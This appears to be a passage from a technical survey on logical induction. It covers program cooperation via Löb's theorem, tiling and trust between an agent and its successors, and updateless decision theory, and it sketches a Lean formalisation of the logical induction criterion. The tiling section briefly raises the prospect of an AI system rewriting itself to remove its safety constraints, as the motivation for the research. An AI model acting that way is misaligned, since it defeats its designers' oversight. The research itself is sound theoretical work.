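When two of these agents repeatedly play a game against each other, each gets on average at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a fixed move. Conversely, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than this, some pair of agents meeting the criterion plays a mixture arbitrarily close to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two such agents can cooperate almost all the time.

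The proof shows how weak the criterion is in this setting. Suppose each agent gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1. Both agents always estimate their reward at 0.6. They usually cooperate, and test hypotheses only on rare days when the other player makes the most damaging reply. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 therefore gets 0.3 on every test, and its record tends to −∞. Defecting on an ordinary day would have yielded 1, but the agents never test the hypothesis then. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that two independently designed agents would cooperate.

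Programs can also cooperate by reading each other's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use provability logic to design programs that cooperate with each other without being identical and never cooperate with a program that defects against them. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. If there is a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, both will find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The same theorem stops an agent from crossing at Troll Bridge. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of game theory in Lean, with an automated system that writes the cooperation proofs.

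FairBot has to wait for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Levine suggests relying on a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" instead, which would avoid the wait, but the program would still need a rule for turning the price into a move. In *prediction based robust cooperation*, Garrabrant considers NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating until both cooperate fully, but either would do better by defecting.

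Garrabrant's alternative agent receives a random prediction of its opponent's move, "cooperate" or "defect", and copies it. The prediction is drawn from the opponent's true probabilities, so the agent never cooperates more often than its opponent. When it plays against a copy of itself, however, any shared probability of cooperation makes the predictions accurate, including zero. To select one of these probabilities, Garrabrant has the players move in turn, each seeing the moves so far. The first player cooperates because it has no prediction to copy, and everyone then cooperates from the start.

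A commenter doubts that this avoids the need for proofs, arguing that real programs would have to produce the predictions themselves, and each would need to prove that the other follows the scheme. That proof would take the same kind of argument from Löb's theorem that FairBot uses, so the programs might as well use that argument to cooperate directly. Garrabrant's scheme assumes accurate predictions from outside, and his open problems include designing agents that cooperate using a logical inductor's own predictions.

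## Tiling and trust in a successor

An agent that can write programs may rewrite itself or build another agent to carry on its work. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust relative to a particular set of possible modifications: one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to make any of those modifications to the other agent. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, even when some of the available modifications would remove the properties. The name is an analogy to a pattern of tiles that repeats across a plane.

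### Löb's theorem and agents that act on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agents act only when they have a proof that the action serves their goal. Proofs are attractive because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the goal has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites.

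Suppose the agent's goal is G, and it takes an action b only if Γ proves "if I do b, then G". It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, so it has to prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G. The agent knows that the successor will do b only if Γ proves that b leads to G. To finish the argument, it needs to infer "b leads to G" from "Γ proves that b leads to G".

Löb's theorem blocks this step. It states that if Γ proves "if Γ proves φ, then φ", then Γ proves φ. In other words, Γ can vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

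1. Suppose Γ proves "if Γ proves φ, then φ", and add "not φ" to Γ as an axiom.
2. The enlarged theory proves that Γ does not prove φ.
3. It therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction from Γ and "not φ" would amount to a proof of φ in Γ.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so Γ proves φ.

If Γ could prove that its own proofs about every action b are sound, it would therefore prove that every action leads to G, including actions that would make G impossible. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could avoid it by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would have to do all of the successor's thinking itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle rules this out by requiring a tiling result to allow for a successor whose actions the first agent cannot predict.

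An agent whose theory consists of Γ plus the axioms "if Γ proves φ, then φ" for every φ can approve a successor that uses the weaker theory Γ. An agent whose theory has a hundred such layers of axioms can approve a chain of a hundred successors, but each has a weaker theory than the one before, and the last cannot approve a successor with the same theory as its own.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove a tiling result. In his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Others still pursue the proof-based approach. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself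 safe, then changes the rule slightly so that the program can trust itself.

### What self-trust leaves out

The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor trusts its own later prices, even when they would differ greatly from its current ones. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that a theory can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only if it already proves φ. However, tiling requires more than the self-trust theorem provides.

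| | The self-trust theorem | What tiling needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent trusts | Later prices | Later actions |
| When the trust holds | In the limit, with no known starting day | On the day the agent decides |
| Whose prices or actions | Those of the same program | Those of a successor that may have different code or axioms |
| What has changed by then | The market has seen more theorems | The rule for choosing actions may have changed too |

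The counterfactual mugging problem shows why an agent can trust a later self's beliefs but not its actions. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of zero. But once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that acts on its latest beliefs refuses. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to change its later self so that it pays after heads, even though it would trust that self's belief about how the coin landed.

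The self-trust theorem holds only in the limit, but an agent may choose a successor only once. The criterion permits absurd prices on any finite number of days, and the agent can't rely on the theorem if it has to choose on one of those days.

Trust can also fail between two logical inductors over the same theory. The criterion does not determine the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the price could be 30 cents in one inductor and 95 cents in another. The first inductor can learn the second's price. If it trusted that price as it trusts its own later prices, it would have to value the sentence at 90 cents or more, but its own price stays at 30 cents.

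Finally, the self-trust theorem is about the output of a fixed program. If the agent replaces its decision rule tomorrow, the old program still has a well-defined price for day 1,000 and the theorem still applies to that price, but the successor may never use it.

### A limited theorem for logical inductors

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions Sam Eisenstat's limited tiling result for logical inductors. Each day an agent chooses action 0 or 1. Its utility is a known, computable function of the infinite sequence of actions. The function is continuous, so actions in the distant future make little difference. The traders can read the agent's past actions. The agent uses its inductor to estimate the utility of each action, assuming it makes all later choices itself, and takes the action with the higher estimate. The theorem rescales utility every day, because otherwise the effect of a single day's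 choice would shrink to zero and the result would be trivial.

Let B be a polynomial-time program that lists actions without consulting the market. The theorem states that, for any fixed number of days c to which its premise applies,

E_t(utility if the agent keeps choosing) ≳ E_t(utility if B chooses for c days and the agent then resumes).

So in the limit, the agent doesn't expect to gain by handing its next c choices to B. For one day, this holds because the agent takes the action it rates highest. For two days, the agent expects that tomorrow it will rate its own choice at least as highly as B's, and by the theorem on no expected net update, its estimate today agrees with the estimate it expects to have tomorrow. The argument then extends to c days, one day at a time.

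The premise requires the agent's expected value for "I choose today's action myself" to approach its expected value for the particular action it would choose, even if B chose the last few actions. The two values must also converge at a rate that an efficient program can bound. An environment can violate the premise by simulating the agent and giving 0 for the action it would take and 1 for the other. The agent then expects 0 from choosing for itself but ½ from each particular action.

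The theorem covers only programs that are much simpler than the agent. The proof requires writing out B's actions in advance, which is impossible if they depend on future prices and usually impractical if they depend on observations. A successor as capable as the agent would use both to choose its actions.

The number of days for which the agent trusts itself also has to stay fixed. If it grew over time, each extra day would add another estimate that has to converge. If the nth estimate took until day 2ⁿ, there might never be a day on which enough of them were accurate. The agent could then believe that a long swim leads to a better island but stay on shore, because it isn't sure enough that it would keep swimming at every stage.

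Eisenstat's setting also avoids most of the difficulties of counterfactual choice, because a known function gives the payoff of every action the agent might have taken. However, this function cannot represent a predictor whose forecast depends on the agent's decision, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Updateless agents

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it pays in counterfactual mugging. In UDT 1.1, the agent uses its prior probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation.

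Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that the problem is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For example, if the agent rewrites itself to press a button tomorrow, the result must be as good as if it had pressed the button tomorrow without the rewrite. Every policy with self-modification therefore has an equally good alternative without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every decision, so no agent has to trust another.

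The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects $4.50 from pressing red and $1 from pressing green, so it presses red. But it would expect $10 if it could press green now and rewrite itself to press green the other time too, so it would prefer to modify itself.

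One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions is also at least as good as the agent's. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent's trust follows almost directly from it. A further theorem reaches the same conclusion from five narrower assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
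- **Fine-grained fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth as much as an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent would make the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** if the agent knows only that its second action will belong to the best pair of actions, it expects at least as much as it would from the best pair it can name.
- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the action that looks best for the second observation alone also belongs to the best pair.
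- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

Under these assumptions, no self-modifying action has a higher expected utility than the best ordinary action. Fairness implies that the value of a self-modification equals the value of a pair of ordinary actions, which is at most the value of the best pair. The last three assumptions imply that the agent expects to get at least the value of the best pair by choosing its own actions one at a time.

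This partly respects the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't need to know what it will do. But Demski and colleagues concede that faith in joint argmax comes close to breaking the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't provide for.

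### Updatelessness without a good prior

Logical inductors can reason about their own expectations, so they seem a natural way to make the theorem more realistic. But UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that always chose its actions using its day-1 prices would ignore everything it had learned since.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses later information unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and you first see some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right when the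 uncertainty is about a coin. The problem is to get the same behaviour when the uncertainty is about mathematics.

It is unclear what a logical inductor observes. Its prices change because it has done more computation, so Demski and colleagues treat its whole price list as the observation. A sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no useful price for that sentence.

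Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction assigns prices to these very long sentences. Today's price of φ, conditional on tomorrow's price list being Q, must equal the price of φ in Q. Today's price must also equal today's expectation of tomorrow's price exactly, not just in the limit. Prices then change by ordinary Bayesian updating on the new list. However, a market could also satisfy these rules by assigning probability 1 to prices never changing, and events to which it had assigned probability zero would then keep occurring.

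Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make UDT 1.0 work in this setting and lead to a better tiling theorem. One condition requires the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. Another, suggested by Martín Soto, requires an agent that believes a universal claim to believe its instances to the same degree, even when the instances are very long sentences.

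*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, weakens the assumption about joint argmax. It lets the agent's expectation fall short of the value of the best pair by some error ε, and shows that a self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. It also combines a Bayesian logical inductor with the auction-based agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which learn the value of their options by testing them. If the same decision recurs and each pair of actions has a stable average reward, the agent's preference for self-modification tends to zero on average.

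In the version with the fewest assumptions about payoffs, the agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but only on a vanishing fraction of rounds. It never has to test a self-modification because, under fairness, each one is equivalent to a pair of ordinary actions.

An average is a weak guarantee for a decision the agent may be unable to reverse. Suppose the agent prefers modifying itself to staying the same by 0.5 on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, and has no preference on other days. Its average preference over the first million days is only 0.0000035, but it would have rewritten itself on day 1. The follow-up also assumes that the successor uses the same inductor as the agent, and leaves open what happens when the successor has its own.

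### Is tiling the right test?

Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by what they cause, fails the test. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes once the predictor has filled them, but if the agent can rewrite itself beforehand, it recommends becoming an agent that takes only one. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that a theory that exposes its own flaws deserves credit for doing so but is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. The paper adds that it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones in case they adopted the correct theory and did worse as a result.

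Defenders of causal decision theory argue from dominance that taking both boxes yields more than taking one, whatever the boxes contain. They can accept that it is advantageous to become someone who takes one box and still deny that taking one box is rational. *Functional Decision Theory* replies that a decision theory should be judged by how much utility it obtains, so the dispute is partly about what a decision theory is for. Whichever side is right, the tiling test matters in practice to someone designing an agent that can edit its own code, because the agent won't keep a rule if it expects to gain by replacing it.

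We also can't rely on a flawed agent to repair itself. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that follows causal decision theory at time t would rewrite itself to choose whatever was best given the causal relations at t. The successor would cooperate with predictors that examined it after the rewrite, but not with those that examined it before.

The same paper shows that a bad rule can pass the stability test. If two copies of a causal agent could each rewrite themselves to cooperate, neither would, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Both therefore keep a rule that serves them badly. Stability is thus only weak evidence for a theory, although a lack of it can count against one.

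A pass also depends on the fairness assumption, since any agent would change its code if someone rewarded it for doing so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a similar assumption for its theorem, that what the agent observes next cannot depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable if nobody can see inside the agent, but less so when other agents read its code, as they do in the program games where FairBot cooperates.

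Demski argues for tiling in *Seeking Collaborators* mainly on safety grounds. He says that designers are in effect fighting their own AI system if it would remove its safety constraints given the chance. A commenter doubts that a full theory of self-modification is necessary and would prefer to study powerful systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed. Demski answers that when we don't understand what an algorithm has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also acknowledges that tiling results are far from yielding practical advice.

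### A conjecture for two inductors

Abram Demski is working on the question of when one logical inductor should trust another, according to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI.

For beliefs, we can adapt the self-trust theorem. Let P be the predecessor's market and Q the successor's, and let s_n be a gradual switch that turns on when Q's price for φ_n on day f(n) rises above p_n. The conjecture would be that

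E_n("[φ_n] × s_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("s_n"),

where the expectations are P's. The example of the consistency of Peano arithmetic shows that this is false for undecidable sentences, so the conjecture needs some premises:

- P and Q are logical inductors over the same deductive process.
- The deductive process settles each φ_n, and an efficient program can find the answer before the next sentence in the sequence comes up.
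- Q also withstands traders that can read P's prices.

The last premise ensures that the successor, Q, is at least as well informed as its predecessor, P. Without it, P might withstand traders fast enough to compute Q's prices. Let φ_n be the sentence "Q's price for φ_n on day f(n) is below 50 cents". Q's price for φ_n would be close to 50 cents, but P could work out that φ_n was false for a particular n, and would then be right not to defer to Q.

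With these premises, the argument for unbiasedness from feedback suggests a proof. If P kept undervaluing the sentences that Q prices highly, a trader could buy them from P. Q's prices are unbiased even on the days this trader selects, so the purchases would pay off on average and the trader would exploit P.

A conjecture about actions is harder to state. Let K_n be the agent's payoff on day f(n) if it keeps its decision rule, and let R_n be its payoff if the nth program on some efficiently generated list chooses instead. We would like E_n(R_n) − E_n(K_n) to have no positive limit point, even when the programs on the list can consult the market's prices. Eisenstat's theorem establishes something like this only for programs that can't consult the prices. A precise version would also have to define R_n for programs the agent never runs, include a fairness condition, and exclude coordination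 failures like the one with the buttons.

For a long chain of successors, it would also need to bound how quickly the possible loss per handover shrinks. Losses of up to 1/n at the nth handover tend to zero but can add up without limit, whereas losses of at most 1/2ⁿ never total more than 1.

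## Writing the criterion in a proof assistant

Someone has to write the logical induction criterion in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, before it can check any proofs about logical inductors. The proof assistant checks that each proof follows from the definitions, but it can't check whether the definitions express the intended criterion. A mistake in them could make every market count as a logical inductor, or none, and Lean would still accept any valid proof based on them.

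*Tiling 3D Space by (Translates of) a Single Polycube is Undecidable* (2026) is a geometry paper with a long Lean proof, but readers have to check only one file, which contains the few definitions and theorem statements that express the result. A second file, which nobody needs to read, connects these to the definitions used in the proof. The same arrangement would suit logical induction, because the most readable definition of a trader is not always the easiest to use in a proof.

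### Sentences, worlds and theorems

The criterion needs very little logic. We start with a type α of atoms, which are sentences not built from others with connectives, and build all other sentences from them with "not" and "and". A world only assigns true or false to each atom, since the truth values of longer sentences follow. Garrabrant and colleagues begin with arbitrary assignments to all sentences and then keep those that respect the connectives. Assigning values only to atoms gives the same plausible worlds without requiring that condition.

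In arithmetic, the atoms include every sentence that begins with "there is", however complicated the rest is. For example, "if 1+1=2 and every x is above 0, then there is a y such that …" contains three atoms: "1+1=2", "there is an x that is not above 0", and the whole final clause. An inequality such as "7 > 1+1" inside the final clause is not a separate atom. The criterion works for any α, so a formalization doesn't need this analysis until a theorem involves arithmetic.

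Using an existing library of formulas may bring in unexpected conventions. The Lean project Formalized Formal Logic uses a calculus for propositional logic that has positive and negated atoms but no separate rule for "not". In such a calculus, negating a longer formula means pushing the negation down to its atoms, so φ and "not not φ" are the same formula. A market can't price them differently, so a trader that buys the cheaper of the two never trades, which is harmless but removes one of the standard examples.

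A deductive process is a function D from days to finite sets of sentences, together with a proof that each set contains the one before.

### Prices, features and traders

A market is a function P that takes a day and a sentence and returns a rational number between 0 and 1. It would be tempting to let an expressible feature be any continuous function of these prices. But a function has no length, and a trader is efficient only if a program can write its formulas quickly. Features therefore have to be syntax, with a separate function that evaluates them. Here is a sketch in Lean:

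```lean
variable {α : Type}

inductive Sentence (α : Type)
  | atom (a : α)
  | neg  (φ : Sentence α)
  | conj (φ ψ : Sentence α)

def Sentence.holds (w : α → Bool) : Sentence α → Bool
  | .atom a   => w a
  | .neg φ    => !(holds w φ)
  | .conj φ ψ => holds w φ && holds w ψ

inductive Feature (α : Type)
  | price   (φ : Sentence α) (day : ℕ)
  | const   (q : ℚ)
  | add     (x y : Feature α)
  | mul     (x y : Feature α)
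  | sup     (x y : Feature α)
  | safeInv (x : Feature α)

def Feature.eval (P : ℕ → Sentence α → ℚ) : Feature α → ℚ
  | .price φ i => P i φ
  | .const q   => q
  | .add x y   => eval P x + eval P y
  | .mul x y   => eval P x * eval P y
  | .sup x y   => max (eval P x) (eval P y)
  | .safeInv x => 1 / max 1 (eval P x)

abbrev Trader (α : Type) := ℕ → List (Sentence α × Feature α)

def worth (P : ℕ → Sentence α → ℚ) (T : Trader α)
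    (w : α → Bool) (n : ℕ) : ℚ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1),
    ((T i).map fun (φ, ξ) =>
      ξ.eval P * ((if φ.holds w then 1 else 0) - P i φ)).sum

def Exploits (D : ℕ → Finset (Sentence α))
    (P : ℕ → Sentence α → ℚ) (T : Trader α) : Prop :=
  let A := {x : ℚ | ∃ n w, (∀ φ ∈ D n, φ.holds w) ∧ x = worth P T w n}
  BddBelow A ∧ ¬ BddAbove A

def Criterion (C : Set (Trader α)) (D : ℕ → Finset (Sentence α))
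    (P : ℕ → Sentence α → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ T ∈ C, ¬ Exploits D P T
```

A strategy is a list of sentences, each with a feature that gives the number of shares to buy. The list has no entry for cash because `worth` subtracts the day's price from the value of each share. Numbering the days from 0 makes no difference. `C` is the set of traders that must not be able to exploit the market.

The sketch omits the conditions that D is nested, that prices lie between 0 and 1, and that the market and D are computable. It also omits the rule that a strategy for day n may not use prices from later days. Without this rule, a trader could buy a share today because its price will rise next week, and MarketMaker would need future prices to set today's.

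Division needs care because Lean defines 1/0 as 0 and would therefore accept an ordinary reciprocal in place of the safe one. Let p be the price of a sentence and let x = max(0, 0.5 − p). Then x/x is 1 when p is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise, so a trader could buy 2(x/x) − 1 shares. This is the abrupt rule that lets a trader exploit any market over Peano arithmetic.

Two further details matter only in later proofs. Brouwer's theorem concerns real-valued prices, so `eval` needs a second version for real numbers and a lemma that the two versions agree on rational prices. A list may also mention the same sentence twice. Buying and selling the same share on one day adds nothing to `worth`, but it would count as two shares in the lemma about return on investment unless the definition of trading volume combines the entries first.

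### How long a formula gets

The sketch stores features as trees, so a formula that uses an earlier result three times contains three copies of it. This causes trouble for the trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that prices converge. Let H_n be the number of shares of φ that the trader holds after day n. Let a_n be a gradual switch that turns on when the price is low, and b_n one that turns on when it is high. The trader's holdings are

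H_n = H_{n−1} + a_n(1 − H_{n−1}) − b_nH_{n−1}.

H_{n−1} appears three times on the right. If we keep substituting until only prices and numbers remain, the formula roughly triples in length every day, and after 20 days it contains 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, copies of the first day's expression. No polynomial-time program can write a formula that grows this fast, so the trader would not be efficiently computable and the proof of convergence would fail.

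Here we can rearrange the formula so that H_{n−1} appears only once:

H_n = a_n + (1 − a_n − b_n)H_{n−1}.

The day's trade is the difference H_n − H_{n−1}, which equals a_n − (a_n + b_n)H_{n−1}. Each day now adds only a few symbols to the tree.

The trader for provability induction is harder to repair. Its purchase on day n depends on u_n, the number of shares it holds that may still be unproved, and u_n is a sum of earlier purchases. If no proofs have arrived, substituting every earlier formula into the current one makes the formula double in length each day. As proofs arrive, different purchases drop out of the sum, so the rearrangement above is hard to apply here.

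Appendix A.2 of the 2016 paper avoids the problem by using named variables. It writes a feature as a short program, with lines such as v₁ := … and v₂ := …, in which each line may use the variables defined before it. The convergence trader can then restate all its earlier definitions on each day n in 3n + 2 lines. In Lean, we would add a constructor for variables to `Feature` and represent a feature as a list of such expressions. If a line refers to a variable that hasn't been defined yet, `eval` can return 0, which keeps every feature continuous.

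The two versions allow different traders. With named variables, n lines that each square the previous result can express p^(2ⁿ), where p is a price. In a tree, p would have to appear at least 2ⁿ times, because each piece of the function a tree computes is a ratio of polynomials with degrees no higher than the number of appearances. Trees therefore give a smaller class of efficient traders, so a market that meets the criterion with named variables also meets it with trees. The converse would need a proof.

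### Polynomial time

Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has a definition of polynomial-time computability. It packages a Turing machine, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine produces the right output within a number of steps given by the polynomial of the input length. Whether a function meets the definition depends on how we encode inputs and outputs as strings. For traders, the day has to be in unary, with n written as n marks. In binary, day 1,000,000 has only 20 digits, so a trader limited to the square of the input length would get 400 steps instead of a trillion. It could not write the convergence trader's formula, which has more than n lines, in 400 steps.

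Polynomial time is easy to define in a proof assistant but laborious to work with. Mathlib's page on it proves the property only for the identity function, but the proofs about logical inductors need dozens of traders, each of which must be shown to run in polynomial time. In *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, Senellart and Gnatenko (2026) argue that machine models with time limits are the main reason proof assistants contain so little complexity theory. They cite a team that wrote about nineteen thousand lines on Turing machines in the proof assistant Rocq and then called such machines "inherently infeasible" for this kind of work.

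Polynomial time can also be described without machines. In the Lean community's online discussions, one contributor proposes defining complexity classes through restricted ways of building functions (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Cobham's theorem supports this approach by showing that the polynomial-time functions are exactly those built from simple functions by composition and a limited form of recursion. Complexitylib, another Lean library, includes a proof. Senellart and Gnatenko instead define classes of yes-or-no problems by the logical formulas that express them. A trader outputs text rather than a yes-or-no answer, so their method would need adapting, for instance by asking whether the kth character of the trader's formula for that day is a given symbol. Their method also has no measure of running time, so it could not define traders limited to n² steps.

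The other option is to leave the class of traders abstract, as `C` in the sketch does, and to assume only what the proofs use. A reasonable list of assumptions would be:

- The class includes a trader that buys one share of a fixed sentence every day.
- Sums and rational multiples of traders in the class are also in it, as are traders that differ from one in the class on only finitely many days.
- A trader may refer to its own earlier trades through named variables.
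- On day n, a trader may use the result of any computation that finishes within n steps.
- One trader may combine a whole sequence of traders, provided that a single efficient program generates all their trades and the kth does nothing before day k.

A full development would also need a class of efficient sequences of sentences and numbers for its traders to use. The proof that a logical inductor exists requires only a program that lists the traders, and uses none of these closure properties.

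Such assumptions should be hypotheses of the theorems, and someone should prove that at least one suitable class of traders satisfies them. Otherwise the assumptions might require so many traders that no computable market could withstand them all, and every theorem about computable markets that do would be vacuously true. The primitive recursive traders are a convenient test case. Their programs use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, and another program can list them all.

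Every polynomial-time trader is primitive recursive, so a market that withstands all primitive recursive traders is also a logical inductor in the original sense. The existence theorem therefore carries over to polynomial time, but theorems about the criterion's consequences do not. For example, if we prove provability induction only for markets that withstand every primitive recursive trader, the proof doesn't cover a market known only to withstand the polynomial-time ones.

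A participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) raises a similar issue about P versus NP, asking whether people want to state the problem itself in Lean or a statement whose equivalence to it "stays on the informal level". With an abstract class of traders, the connection to polynomial time stays informal until someone proves that the polynomial-time traders have the listed properties.

### Inconsistent theories

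Every market is a logical inductor over an inconsistent deductive process, and the sketch reproduces this without a special case. If no day has a plausible world, the set `A` is empty, and in Lean an empty set is bounded both above and below.

Budgeter needs special handling when there are no plausible worlds, because it multiplies a trade by the smallest of several factors, one for each plausible world. In Lean, the infimum of an empty set of real numbers is 0 by convention, which would cancel the trade. This would make the lemma about Budgeter false, because the lemma requires the trades of a trader that has never reached its limit to stay unchanged. Including the number 1 among the factors fixes this. No factor is ever above 1, so the addition doesn't affect the minimum when plausible worlds exist, and it leaves the trade unchanged when none exist.

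It is better to add consistency as a hypothesis to the theorems that need it than to require it of every deductive process. That requirement would weaken the existence theorem, which covers all deductive processes, and rule out conditioning on a sentence that the theory refutes. Provability induction, for example, needs the hypothesis because an inconsistent theory both proves and refutes every sentence, so the prices would have to approach both $1 and $0. In Lean, the hypothesis would be that for every n, some world makes every sentence in D_n true.

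### Whether the market must be computable

Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as a computable sequence of price lists, but their definition of exploitation also covers uncomputable sequences. A formal version can therefore treat computability as a separate condition. The proofs of convergence and provability induction then apply to uncomputable markets too, because traders' formulas take the prices as inputs and don't calculate them. Introspection still needs a computable market, because Γ has to be able to prove what the prices are.

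The existence theorem then has to state both that the market is computable and that it meets the criterion. Computable here means that a single program takes n and φ and returns P_n(φ). Requiring each day's price list to be computable separately would be too weak. Any list with only finitely many nonzero prices is computable, since a program can contain the whole list, so this requirement would not exclude any market whose daily lists are all of this kind.

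Lean's library has one notion of computability based on recursive functions and another based on Turing machines. Lean's *General recursive equals Turing computable* presents their equivalence as a problem to formalise and outlines an informal solution. Someone who used recursive functions for markets and Turing machines for traders could state the criterion without proving this equivalence. But to prove that LIA is computable, they would have to translate the traders' machines into recursive functions.

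### Testing the definition

Senellart and Gnatenko looked for other machine-checked work on complexity and excluded several projects whose main theorems were empty or unproved. Some theorems reduced to "True", and others relied on complexity classes that the project had introduced as axioms instead of defining. We can guard against this by proving small theorems that we already know to be true.

The first result to prove should be that buying one share of "1+1=2" every day exploits a market that always prices the sentence at 50 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but the Lean proof must also supply a plausible world for every day, so it will fail if we forget to assume that D is consistent. The proof must also show that the trader belongs to `C`. With the machine-based definition, this means constructing a Turing machine that ignores its input and writes a fixed order.

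| Statement to prove | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|
| Each day's trade is worth zero at that day's prices | Free shares, because the cash term is missing |
| Every feature is a continuous function of the prices | Ordinary division |
| A fixed price of 50 cents for "1+1=2" is exploitable | A criterion that every market meets |
| Buying a share of φ at 50 cents every day does not exploit the market if D never settles φ | A missing limit on losses |
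| Fixed prices of 40 cents for φ and 60 for "not not φ" are exploitable even if D proves nothing | Worlds that ignore the connectives |
| Fixed prices of 30 cents each for φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" are exploitable if D proves only "not both φ and ψ" | Counting only payouts from proved sentences |

In the last row, the trader buys "φ or ψ" and sells φ and ψ separately, which brings in 30 cents a day. Once D rules out φ and ψ both being true, the shares cancel in every plausible world, although D may never settle any of the three sentences.

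Another test checks that the worlds in the definition of exploitation can differ from day to day. It uses a simpler variant of Appel's trader against constant prices. For an unknown string of bits, let the price of "the first 1 is in place n" always be 1/2ⁿ dollars. On day n, the trader spends $1 on 2ⁿ shares of that sentence, and it sells them at the same price the next day. If the first 1 is in place n, the trader's net worth on day n is 2ⁿ − 1 dollars. Its net worth therefore has no upper limit across all worlds, and the trader exploits the market. But in any single world, its net worth is above zero on at most one day. A definition that required unbounded net worth in one fixed world would wrongly imply that this trader does not exploit the market.

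We should also check that some market can meet the criterion over a consistent process. The easiest case is a language with a single atom, which D proves on day 1. If the market prices every true sentence at $1 and every false one at $0, each trade is worth $0 in the only plausible world, so no trader can exploit the market. This test is weak because the market would pass even if we mistakenly allowed traders to use ordinary division. That mistake would make the criterion impossible to meet over Peano arithmetic, so the table includes a separate test for continuity.

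## Which theorems can be machine-checked, and with how much machinery

Theorems about logical inductors differ greatly in what a proof assistant needs, beyond the definitions, to check them. Some require only sums and limits, while others require a theory of running time or a formal account of how to represent programs in arithmetic. The table starts with the least demanding theorems.

| Result | What its proof needs |
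|---|---|
| Prices converge if the market withstands a particular kind of trader | Finite sums and limits |
| For any countable family of traders, some market withstands them all | Brouwer's fixed point theorem |
| LIA is computable | Formulas encoded as data, checks that always finish, and a way to run a program for a limited time |
| The theorems hold for markets that withstand polynomial-time traders | A proof that each trader in the arguments runs in polynomial time |
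| Introspection and self-trust | Sentences of arithmetic that describe the market's prices |

### Arguments about a trader's money

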